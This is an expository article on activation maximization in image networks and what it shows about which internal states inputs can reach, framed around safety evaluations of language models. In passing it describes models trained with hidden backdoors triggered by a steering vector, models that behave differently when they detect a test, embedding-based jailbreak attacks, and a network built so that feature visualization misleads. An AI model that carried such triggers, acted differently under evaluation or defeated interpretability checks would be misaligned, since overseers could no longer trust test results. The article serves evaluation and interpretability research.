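# What activation maximization in vision models shows about the neuron states that inputs can reach

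## What it means for an input to reach a neuron state

Activation maximization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher picks one neuron in a trained network, usually an image classifier, and has a computer adjust an image until that neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images often look unlike any photograph, and they often activate the neuron much more strongly than any photograph in a large collection does. Feature visualization uses this technique to show people what a neuron responds to, usually with added constraints that keep the image legible.

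These excess responses bear on the wider question of how many combinations of neuron values specially designed inputs could produce beyond those that ordinary inputs produce. In principle, a network's neurons could take a vast number of combinations of values, and ordinary inputs produce only some of them. The question matters in practice for language models because researchers now test these models' safety partly by changing the values inside them directly, without looking for an input that would have the same effect.

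### Layers, units and states

A deep network is a chain of layers, each a function that takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, write a language model this way, and the same description fits an image model. If $F_0$ turns the raw input $x$ into numbers and $F_1, F_2, \dots$ are the layers that follow, then the numbers present after layer $l$ are

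$$f_l(x) = F_l(F_{l-1}(\cdots F_0(x) \cdots)).$$

The later layers work from $f_l(x)$ alone, so two inputs that agree at this point lead to the same output.

A unit is one neuron, channel or other single number that the network computes while processing an input. In an image network, a channel is one detector applied at every location in the picture. The unit's value on a given input is its activation. *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) defines activation space as all possible combinations of neuron activations. For a layer with $d$ units, this space has $d$ dimensions, and each point in it is a joint state of the layer, meaning the values of all its units at once. A unit can also be a direction in this space that doesn't belong to any single neuron. Sparse autoencoder latents are directions of this kind. A separate network learns them from recorded activations, and each is meant to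 represent one concept.

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. Before the first layer, the model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token position then carries a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The joint state of a layer therefore includes one vector per position, but many experiments compare the vector at only one position.

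Now let $X$ be the set of inputs that somebody is allowed to give the network. The reachable set of layer $l$ is the image of $X$ under $f_l$:

$$f_l(X) = \{\, f_l(x) : x \in X \,\}.$$

A joint state is reachable if it belongs to this set, meaning some permitted input produces it while the network runs unmodified. A value of one unit is reachable if the unit takes that value in at least one state in the set. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) remark in a footnote to *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the maps between layers are typically not surjective (their outputs don't cover the whole target space), so there are internal states that no real input induces.

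The definition is incomplete until we specify $X$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the steps between neighbouring brightness levels are so fine that an optimizer can treat each number as continuous. Tokens cannot be varied continuously, and a blend of two tokens is generally not a token, as Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taming AI Bots*. A third choice of $X$, between these two, allows any embedding vectors, including ones that belong to no token. Someone with access to a language model's code can feed these in directly by skipping the lookup step.

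*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) shows how much this third choice adds. It tests defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse). The attacker adjusted the embeddings of a harmful request for 500 steps to make a harmful reply more likely. When the attacker could change every coordinate, the attacks succeeded essentially always, whatever the defence. A useful comparison of the defences required limiting the attacker to a fraction of the coordinates, for instance 112 of the 3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The experiments measured outputs, so they give little evidence about which internal states the attacks passed through. But they do show that what inputs can do to a model depends on which inputs are allowed.

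### Four questions under one name

People who disagree about whether inputs can reach a state are often answering different questions. One source of confusion is that units which can each reach a value separately may not be able to reach those values together. Suppose a toy network takes one number $x$ as input and has two units, one computing $\max(0, x)$ and the other $\max(0, -x)$. Either unit can take the value 3, but no input produces the joint state (3, 3), because $x$ would have to be both 3 and −3. Real layers have thousands of units that all depend on the same input, so a list of the values each unit can take alone omits how the units constrain one another.

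When Casper and colleagues edit activations during training, they clip the edited values to the minimum and maximum that occur on unedited inputs in the same batch, to lower the risk of moving into an irrelevant part of the space. Limits of this kind use the natural range, the span of values that units take on some stated set of ordinary inputs, as a stand-in for relevance. These limits form a box in the space of neuron states. In the toy network, inputs between −3 and 3 give a box with a corner at (3, 3), a state that no input produces. The box may also be too small, if unusual inputs can drive units beyond the natural range.

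Whether an input reaches a state also depends on how close it must come. A prompt is a finite string over a finite vocabulary, so all prompts together produce at most a countable set of states in a continuous space. If reaching a state requires an exact match, nearly every point in activation space is unreachable. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a result of this kind for steering, the practice of adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. They leave open how near a prompt might come to a steered state. The number of digital images is finite, so requiring an exact match leads to much the same conclusion for images and cannot distinguish vision from text.

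Under a looser standard, a state $h$ is reachable within $\varepsilon$ if some permitted input $x$ satisfies $\lVert h - f_l(x) \rVert \le \varepsilon$. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply a similar tolerance to outputs in *GenCtrl*. They define the set of outputs that a user can reach through dialogue, show that it is countable when the inputs are strings, and then allow a margin of error. For example, if a user wants a formality score of exactly one third, any score within 0.05 of that is close enough.

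The distance between two states, though, is a poor guide to whether the later layers treat them alike, which is usually what matters. In the embedding attacks described above, the successful vectors had nearly the same length and direction as the token embeddings they started from, yet the model went from refusing to complying, so a small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee the same answer. A prompt and an edit can also lead to the same answer from internal states that are far apart. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, moved two models toward the desired answers with steering vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in state for the same task.

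A reachable state may also be impossible to find. A state is findable if a known search method can produce an input that reaches it using a feasible amount of computation. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an online research post, describes a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody knew the factors when the post appeared. An input that triggers the misbehaviour exists because the factors exist, but a tester would have to factor the number to construct it. A reader's comment under another post, *Latent Adversarial Training*, simplifies the case to one unit whose activation is very large when the factors are present and very small otherwise. Activation maximization would fail on that unit, but the failure would not be evidence that the high value is unreachable. In harder cases,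 nobody knows whether the trigger condition can be satisfied, so nobody knows whether the input exists.

Exhaustive search is infeasible. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ such strings.

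"Some input" may mean any input or only an ordinary one. Soatto and colleagues study which neural states a person can bring about in a chatbot through prompts. They restrict most of their analysis to sentences that a human could have spoken and would understand, because arbitrary token strings are mostly gibberish. They add that restricting inputs and outputs to meaningful sentences may leave some information in the model's weights inaccessible from outside, while arbitrary inputs could in theory let an adversary extract the weights. The gap between the two readings is hard to judge from ordinary use, because a few well-chosen tokens can still produce an output that is very improbable after normal text. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), a study of which next tokens a short added prompt can force from a language model, concludes that likelihood measures cannot guarantee that an output is out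 of reach.

### Why safety tests depend on the answer

The usual way to test a language model for dangerous behaviour is to send it prompts and read the replies. Che and colleagues observe that the worst behaviour found this way is only a lower bound on the worst that inputs could elicit, which is the reason for editing activations instead. *Latent Adversarial Training* argues for this by describing a "Surgeon" that alters the internal state of an "Agent" during training. The Surgeon can expose the RSA-2048 model by finding the internal change that the factors would cause and making it directly, without having to factor the number.

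If the goal is a model that never writes the word "kill", an unrestricted Surgeon can always force the word out with large enough edits near the output, and we learn nothing about the model. The post therefore proposes limits, such as avoiding the last few layers, editing no more than about a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each edit. The comment about the RSA-2048 unit is an objection to the cap on edit size. If the dangerous unit moves only a little on ordinary inputs and very far on the rare one, a cap based on ordinary inputs excludes the state that the test is supposed to cover. Where to set the cap depends on how far real inputs can drive a unit, which is what activation maximization measures in vision models.

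Jiang and colleagues describe a test whose meaning depends on whether inputs can reach the states it creates. They trained three small models to refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply when one fixed vector, 6 percent as long as a typical activation vector, is added at a middle layer. Tests on prompts could not consistently distinguish these models from the safe originals. An optimized, size-limited edit to the activations produced harmful compliance on 54 to 86 percent of prompts in the trained models, compared with 3 to 48 percent in the originals. This is a vulnerability for a model with public weights, since anyone who downloads it can make the edit. If people can use the model only through a chat window, the result matters to them only if some prompt can produce a state with a similar effect, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that prompting alone is enough.

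Hua and colleagues (2026) put editing to a different use in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to behave differently when it detects a test, then used steering to suppress the detection, so that the model acted during the test as it would in deployment. This worked in a case where they knew the right answer. With an unfamiliar model, an evaluator would have to trust that the steered state resembles one that real deployment produces.

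Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which they had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge. Attacks on embeddings and hidden activations tended to succeed on the same models as attacks through prompts. The correlation was weaker for a private set of attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. A parallel jailbreaking experiment found no clear correlation across nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Even a strong correlation would not show that inputs can reach the states produced by the attacks on embeddings and activations, because a model can be vulnerable to both kinds of attack for unrelated reasons.

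Tests that leave activations unedited have the opposite weakness, because they can miss reachable states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into readable text. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. The states recorded in unedited runs are certainly reachable, since inputs produced them. But auditors see only the states that their own prompts produce, and an adversary's stranger prompts may produce others.

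### The argument from optimized images, and its rival

Activation maximization seems to offer evidence on how large that unseen remainder is. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Optimized images drive single units beyond their natural range.
2. So the natural range understates what inputs can reach.
3. What holds for single units holds for joint states.
4. What holds for images holds for text.

If all four hold, prompts can put a language model into states well outside those that ordinary text produces, and a safety test that edits activations past the natural range may produce states that a user could also cause.

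The usual measure for the first step is the activation ratio, which is the activation on the optimized image divided by the highest activation found in a dataset. A ratio above 1 means that the image has left the natural range. If any image is allowed, the second step then follows almost by definition for a single unit. The third step requires an inference, and the toy network shows that this inference can fail. The fourth step replaces one $X$ with another.

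The same observations also support a competing inference, that few of the reachable states matter in practice and that tests that edit activations far beyond the natural range mostly raise false alarms. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimization without constraints yields images full of noise, which seem to activate neurons in ways that "don't occur in real life". On this view, the extreme values come from inputs that nobody sends, and searches in text often stall because, as Casper and colleagues note, gradient methods cannot work on tokens directly.

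Both inferences could be right, because they concern different sets of neuron states. The four-step argument is about the states that at least one possible input can reach, while the rival inference is about the states that ordinary inputs reach and that a search can find. They conflict when an adversary chooses the input, because an adversary doesn't need it to look natural and is willing to run a long search. The strangeness of the images then offers no protection, so the rival inference has to depend on the search being difficult, and a better method can make it easier.

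## How activation maximization works and how far it exceeds natural activations

Activation maximization treats the choice of an image as an optimization problem. The weights of a trained network stay fixed, so the activation $a_i(x)$ of unit $i$ depends only on the image $x$. The aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} a_i(x),$$

the image in the permitted set $X$ that gives the unit its highest activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under this name. Neuroscientists had pursued a similar goal since the 1950s by showing an animal many images while recording from a cell. With an artificial network, the simplest counterpart is to run a whole dataset through it and pick out the images with the highest activations. Erhan and colleagues saw no need to stay within a dataset when a computer could construct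 the image, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that constructing one takes less computation than searching a large collection.

### From noise to an optimized image

The search usually starts from random noise. For every pixel, the computer calculates how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Together these numbers form the gradient, and the computer moves the image a small step in the gradient's direction:

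$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a_i(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares this loop with ordinary training, which also follows gradients but adjusts the weights instead of the image. The loop ends when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a fixed number of steps.

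A step can push a pixel outside the range that an image file can store. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one remedy is to clip a value of 1.2 back to 1 before the next step. Erhan and colleagues instead rescaled the whole image after each step so that its norm, the length of the vector of pixel values, equalled the average norm in the dataset. Single pixels could still leave the range from 0 to 1, and when the researchers prevented this for images of handwritten digits, the results got worse. Impossible brightness values did no harm for their purpose, which was to get a picture of what the unit detects. But an image with such values lies outside $X$, so it doesn't count as evidence of what inputs can reach.

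Those first experiments used small networks and images of at most 28 by 28 pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the method to convolutional image classifiers, which most of the later measurements also used.

The quantity to maximize can also vary. In a convolutional network, a channel has one value at each location in the picture, and a neuron is the channel's value at one location. *Feature Visualization* lists objectives for a neuron, a channel, a whole layer and an output class, and uses the channel objective for most of its images. A channel's total is easier to raise than any one of its values. Suppose a channel detects honeycomb on a 14 by 14 grid of locations. A photograph with honeycomb in one corner might excite it at 20 of the 196 locations. An image with honeycomb everywhere excites it at all 196, so the total rises almost tenfold even though every value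 stays within its natural range. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) observe in *VITAL* that repetitive patterns typically inflate activations in the classic methods. A large ratio for a channel total is therefore weak evidence that any one neuron has exceeded what photographs produce.

For an output class there is a choice between two numbers. The network first computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

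$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A clear photograph may already bring a class's probability close to its maximum of 1, so optimized images can greatly exceed natural ones only in the logit. *Feature Visualization* also reports that optimizing logits produces better-looking images than optimizing probabilities. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is to lower the scores of the competing classes.

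### Why every result is a lower bound

An image that gives a unit an activation of 72 proves that the unit can reach 72, but another image might produce a higher activation. The activation of a unit deep in a network is a non-convex function of the image, so it can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at one that isn't the highest. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation. This agreement is encouraging, but runs that start in the same region of image space may all miss a higher peak elsewhere.

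The true maximum is still finite if every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, because the permitted images then form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set always attains a finite maximum. Without that limit, one could often raise the activation without end by raising the contrast of a suitable image, because many units in image networks have no upper bound. For example, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its value grows without limit as $z$ grows.

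Proving a useful ceiling is harder than finding a high value. One method calculates the range of each unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and so on. For the toy network whose two units are never active together, with inputs between −3 and 3, this method gives the sum of the two units a ceiling of 6, but the true maximum is 3. Such overestimates tend to compound from layer to layer. For a unit in a deep network, researchers typically know a value that some image reaches and a provable ceiling far above it, but have little idea where between them the maximum lies.

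### The overshoot in a linear unit

Optimized images can exceed natural ones by a wide margin even when the network does nothing complicated. Take a unit that adds up the pixels of an image with fixed weights. The image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the unit measures each one from mid-grey:

$$a(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i\,(x_i - 0.5), \qquad w_i = \pm 0.01.$$

The best image is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. Every pixel then contributes $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$, and the total is 50.

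If we draw images at random, with independent pixels that average mid-grey and have a standard deviation of 0.25, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The variance of the total is $10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.25^2 = 0.0625$, so its standard deviation is 0.25, and the best image lies 200 standard deviations above the average. The highest value in a sample of 1.4 million such images would be about five standard deviations above the average, or 1.25, which makes the activation ratio about 40.

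Strong contrast explains only a small part of this. If the best image uses the greys 0.25 and 0.75 instead of black and white, its pixels deviate from mid-grey by no more than those of a random image typically do, and it still produces an activation of 25, or 100 standard deviations. The rest comes from the arrangement of the pixels. When all $n$ contributions have the same sign, the total grows in proportion to $n$, while the spread from random contributions grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the gap widens as images get larger. Shifting every pixel by just 0.01 in the helpful direction raises the activation by 1, or four standard deviations, though a person would hardly see a difference. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that activation maximization starting from a real photograph easily produces an adversarial example, an image that looks almost unchanged but that the network classifies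 as something else.

In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels resemble one another, and training fits a network's filters to patterns that recur in photographs, so the pixels' contributions line up much more often than they would if pixels were independent. Suppose every image contains, to a varying degree, a pattern with the same layout of light and dark as the unit's weights, and that this pattern accounts for 4 percent of each pixel's variance. The standard deviation of the activation then rises from 0.25 to about 5, so five standard deviations are about 25 and the ratio falls from 40 to about 2. A modest match between filter and photographs closes most of the gap, and only measurements on trained networks can determine how good the match is.

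### Ratios in seven convolutional networks

Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, made such measurements on a large scale. They designed their search method, XDream, to also work on living neurons, where a gradient can't be computed because nobody can read out the connections. It needs only the activation that each image produces.

The method relies on an image generator, a separate network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a picture. The search begins with 20 random codes. The generator draws a picture from each code, the experimenters record the target unit's activation for each picture, and a genetic algorithm produces 20 new codes. The algorithm makes each new code by picking two parent codes, favouring those with high activations, mixing their components and randomly altering half of the result. After 500 rounds,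 the unit has processed 10,000 pictures.

Xiao and Kreiman applied this to seven networks. Six classify ImageNet photographs: CaffeNet (a close relative of the 2012 classifier AlexNet), two ResNets, Inception-v3, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The seventh, PlacesCNN, classifies scenes. They took an early, a middle, a late and an output layer from each network, and 100 random units from nearly every layer, about 2,800 in all. In convolutional layers they used only the neuron at the centre of the picture, so repeating a pattern across the image could not inflate the result as it does a channel's total. The natural baseline was each unit's highest activation over all 1,431,167 images in their copy of ImageNet, which included CaffeNet's training photographs.

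One example is the CaffeNet output unit for goldfish. The ImageNet image that activated it most, a photograph of a goldfish, gave an activation of 40.55. The optimized image gave 72.42, which is 1.79 times as high.

According to Xiao and Kreiman, the ratio exceeded 1 for the "vast majority" of units. They plot the ratios by layer but don't give a percentage. In all seven networks, the late layers reached higher ratios than the early and output layers, and in most networks the middle layers did too. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) add a statistical test for each of the 28 layers and find ratios reliably above 1 in 26 of them. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the optimized images did not clearly beat the best of 10,000 random photographs.

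Ratios may be low in early layers because a neuron there responds to a small patch of the image, so there are fewer pixels to line up than in the linear unit's case. More than a million photographs also cover the possible patches fairly well. Output units may have low ratios because training directly raises their scores on photographs of the right class, so the best photographs may already match them closely. Both explanations are conjectures.

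The measured ratios are also likely to be too low, especially in later layers. When Xiao and Kreiman repeated the search from ten different random starts, the final activations typically varied by less than 10 percent. Starting from each unit's 20 best ImageNet photographs instead led to higher values. In CaffeNet's output layer, the median ratio was higher when the search started from the 20 best photographs than from the 20 worst, by about 0.7 with one method of converting photographs into codes and about 0.1 with the other. So the random starts gave similar results but missed better images. Two other gradient-free algorithms outperformed the genetic one in CaffeNet's later layers, and all of these searches covered only images that the generator could produce. But in an early CaffeNet layer, good starting images made no difference, which suggests that the search had come closer to the maximum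 there.

Even a crude search can find these inputs. This one used no weights or gradients, and 10,000 trials were enough to produce higher activations than 1.4 million photographs did. Anyone who can read a unit's activation can run it, but a user who sees only the network's final answer can't, unless the target is an output score that the system displays.

### Neurons in monkeys, and a second image generator

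In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used XDream on biological neurons, for which it was designed. They first checked it on CaffeNet, where the image for the honeycomb unit reached about 1.4 times the ImageNet maximum. They then ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, in a brain region that responds to complex shapes. The response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of them. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthetic response was stronger in 24 of those. Monkeys can view only a limited number of images, and the study's large set of natural images held 2,550, so the recordings are a less demanding test of whether synthetic images exceed natural ones than the comparison with ImageNet.

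The maximum that a search finds also depends on which generator supplies the images. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran parallel searches with two generators. DeePSim, from the family that Xiao and Kreiman used, produces texture-like images without coherent objects, while BigGAN produces photorealistic objects. In convolutional networks, DeePSim led to higher activations in every layer tested, including the final object-classification layer, with both gradient ascent and gradient-free search. Restricting $X$ to realistic images therefore lowers the maximum found, so the size of a measured excess depends partly on how much freedom the generator allows.

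The monkeys' neurons only partly followed this pattern. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, all 10 searches with textures succeeded and none of the 10 with realistic objects did. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing, the success rates were nearly equal (67 and 65 of 106), and the two kinds of image produced similar final firing rates. In the artificial networks, by contrast, photorealistic searches did worse than texture searches at every depth.

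### Vision transformers and other newer networks

Transformers have become common in vision since Xiao and Kreiman's networks, which date from 2012 to 2016. They cut an image into patches and carry a vector for each patch from layer to layer, much as a language model does for each token. In principle, activation maximization works on them unchanged. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to three convolutional networks and to the transformer ViT-B/16. For the transformer's inner layers, they chose one coordinate of the vector, combined its values over all patches and optimized the image for 1,000 steps. This objective is the transformer's equivalent of a channel objective, so repeated patterns can inflate it in the same way. Zhu and Cangelosi judge the results by how the images look, for example periodic dots and stripes in the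 first two layers, which does not show how far the activations exceed those of photographs.

Much recent work has moved away from high activations. Görgün and colleagues search for an image whose activations in selected layers have the same distribution as those of real images, rather than one that maximizes activation. They tested this on ResNet50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and large vision transformers, and people found the resulting images easier to understand. By design, the activations stay near the natural range. This makes sense for explaining what a unit detects, but it leaves few published ratios of maximized to natural activations for current architectures.

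*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a ratio of optimized to natural response for a modern video network, V-JEPA 2. A second model, TRIBE v2, uses V-JEPA 2's activations to predict how strongly regions of the human brain would respond to the same video. An input optimized for the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, produced a predicted response of about 0.34. This was roughly four times the response to a colour portrait converted to greyscale and repeated for 64 frames. The comparison doesn't show that the response left the natural range, because a different face, or real video of a moving one, might have scored much higher. For the same reason, it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the optimizer found a pattern that produces a stronger response than photographs can.

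### Double the record, or far beyond it

These ratios compare optimized inputs with very different baselines:

| Unit | Natural baseline | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish output, CaffeNet | Best of 10,000 photographs | 2.4 | Xiao and Kreiman |
| Goldfish output, CaffeNet | Best of 1,431,167 images | 1.8 | Xiao and Kreiman |
| Honeycomb output, CaffeNet | Best of more than 1.4 million images | 1.4 | Ponce and colleagues |
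| Predicted face-area response, V-JEPA 2 with TRIBE v2 | One photograph | 4 | *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* |

The two goldfish rows concern the same unit and the same optimized image. The highest activation from a photograph was 30.67 among 10,000 random ImageNet photographs and 40.55 in the whole collection. Across CaffeNet's layers, Xiao and Kreiman found that each tenfold increase in the number of photographs raises the natural maximum by roughly the same amount. For the goldfish unit, the two figures imply an increase of about 4.6. If that trend continued, the best of five billion photographs would reach about 57, lowering the ratio to 1.3, and it would take roughly ten trillion photographs to match the optimized image. This extrapolation rests on only two points, and the curve may well flatten. The variety of photographs also matters. In CaffeNet's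 output layer, photographs from only ten categories gave clearly lower maxima than the same number drawn from all of ImageNet.

The numerator and denominator of the activation ratio are therefore both lower bounds, because a better search would raise the first and more photographs would raise the second. The results still show that, for most units in these convolutional networks, some image produces a higher activation than any of 1.4 million ImageNet images does. For single units, that is enough to support the first two steps of the argument from optimized images.

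How far images can push a unit beyond its natural range is less certain, and for output units the ratio is a poor measure of it. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit has no meaningful zero. If CaffeNet added 100 to every class score, it would classify every image as before, but the goldfish ratio would drop from 1.79 to 1.23. The problem is smaller for ReLU units, because zero means the unit is inactive. Measuring the distance from the average in standard deviations would avoid the problem and could give a different impression. In the correlated version of the linear unit, the best image produces only twice the activation of the best of 1.4 million random images, but that activation is ten standard deviations above the average, and a random sample would need around $10^{23}$ images to contain one that high.

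How far inputs can push a unit past its highest recorded value affects how large an edit a safety test can justify. If units in a language model behaved like the goldfish unit, which nothing here establishes, the vision results would support raising one unit to nearly twice its highest recorded value, because some input might do the same. They would not support raising it tenfold, or using steering vectors like those of Shih and colleagues, which shift many units at once and are dozens of times as long as a typical natural change.

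Tests can also set their limits too low. Casper and colleagues take their limits from a training batch, which usually holds far fewer than 10,000 inputs. For the goldfish unit, even the highest activation among 10,000 photographs was almost a quarter below the ImageNet maximum. A limit taken from a small batch would exclude values that ordinary photographs produce, as well as those that only optimized images reach.

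## Whether unnatural images count as evidence

Many of the images that produce these high activations are mostly fine, repetitive noise, so a sceptic may object that the activations are artefacts of the optimization and provide no evidence of how the network really behaves. Judging this objection requires knowing why the images look this way and what happens inside a network that processes them.

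### Why optimized images are noisy

The noise is mostly high-frequency, meaning brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. *Feature Visualization* reports that a long search usually brings out some of what the neuron detects along with the noise. It attributes part of the noise to layers that skip positions, such as strided convolutions. For example, a filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall under two filter positions and pixel 4 under only one, so the gradient tends to be larger at every other pixel. Gradient ascent adds this alternating pattern to the image at every step.

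Uneven coverage can't be the whole explanation. The patches in a standard vision transformer don't overlap, so they cover every pixel exactly once, but images optimized for these networks are noisy too. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues optimized ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 output classes and found far more high-frequency content in them than in ImageNet photographs. They didn't see this in older convolutional networks such as VGG. The noise may arise because photographs contain few strong high-frequency patterns, so training does little to make a network insensitive to them. The problem also occurs when the target is a direction in activation space. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimized images to match directions that stand for concepts such as "boat", and reported that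 the naive method often produces artefacts like those in adversarial examples.

### Each constraint asks a different question

Researchers who want legible pictures constrain the search. *Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum of options, from unconstrained optimization to choosing photographs from a dataset. In terms of which neuron states can be reached, moving toward the dataset end mostly means shrinking the permitted set $X$.

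A mild constraint subtracts a penalty $R(x)$ for roughness, such as the total difference between neighbouring pixels, and maximizes

$$a(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Let $x_\lambda$ be the best image under this objective. No image that is equally smooth or smoother can have a higher activation, because it would then have scored better than $x_\lambda$. The penalized search therefore finds the highest activation among images with $R(x) \le R(x_\lambda)$, which is the same as removing all rougher images from $X$. It removes some legitimate images too, since sharp edges also count as roughness.

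Another constraint is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. This disfavors patterns that work only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. The search then estimates how high an activation can go if it has to persist when the image moves slightly, as a printed picture would if someone held it in front of a camera.

Learned priors are stricter. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) searches only among images that a trained generator can produce, as XDream later did. *DEXTER* (2025) instead learns a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion, so $X$ contains only images that Stable Diffusion produces from text. *Feature Visualization* warns that with a strong prior, it is hard to tell which parts of an image come from the network under study and which from the prior. This is a problem when the image is supposed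 to explain a neuron, but not when the question is which states inputs can reach, because the image produces the activation regardless of how it was made.

Restricting the set of permitted images cannot raise the true maximum, and in practice the drop can be large. Fel and colleagues reached a class logit of 3.22 in FlexiViT, a vision transformer, using the method of *Feature Visualization* with its random transformations, and 12.4 without them. *DiG-IN* (2023), which also uses an image generator, notes that an earlier, less constrained procedure activates neurons more strongly but produces images that show mostly artificial patterns.

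Some techniques produce cleaner images without shrinking $X$. *Feature Visualization* also describes images as sums of waves and adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. This keeps every image available and does not move the peaks of the activation, but the search follows a different path and may stop at a different peak, often a less noisy one.

### How the network processes an optimized image

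An image could look strange to people and still affect the network much as a photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this in Inception-V1, the network that *Feature Visualization* illustrates under the name GoogLeNet. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and optimized ten images for each class's output unit. They compared these images with photographs at each layer, using a rank correlation that is high when the layer's units have a similar order of activation for both images.

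Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the similarity scores so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored close to 0, so an image optimized for "cat" was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph of an aeroplane is. The similarity rose only in the last third of the network.

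A reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar image might give the same result, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from NINCO, a dataset of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were still much more similar to each other than optimized images were to photographs of their class, so ordinary unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result.

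This is a serious problem for using the images to explain how the network recognizes cats, because the optimized image activates the cat unit by a different route. The result also suggests that optimized images put the intermediate layers into unusual joint states, but it doesn't prove this, since an aeroplane photograph would also score 0 against cats and the states it produces are natural. Görgün and colleagues provide more direct evidence from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50. When they plotted its activations in two dimensions, photographs of five dog breeds formed five clusters, while images optimized for the same breeds with a method based on *Feature Visualization* formed a single cluster away from all the photographs. Plots of this kind distort distances, and this one covers only five classes, so it is suggestive at best.

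### Units that only optimized images activate

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which a unit's behaviour on photographs is unrelated to its optimized image. Their first construction uses a small classifier to distinguish photographs from images produced during optimization. They trained it on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from various stages of optimization, and it was 99.49 percent accurate on new images.

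Let $E$ be the detector's output, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. Let $F$ be a unit that responds to feathers, $D$ a unit that responds to donuts, and $k$ a number at least as large as any value that either of them takes. The new unit computes

$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k).$$

The first term is zero for a photograph, so $A$ equals $F$, and the second term is zero for an optimized image, so $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in every photograph that the detector classifies correctly, but activation maximization produces a picture of a donut. When Geirhos and colleagues manipulated every output unit of Inception-V1 in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

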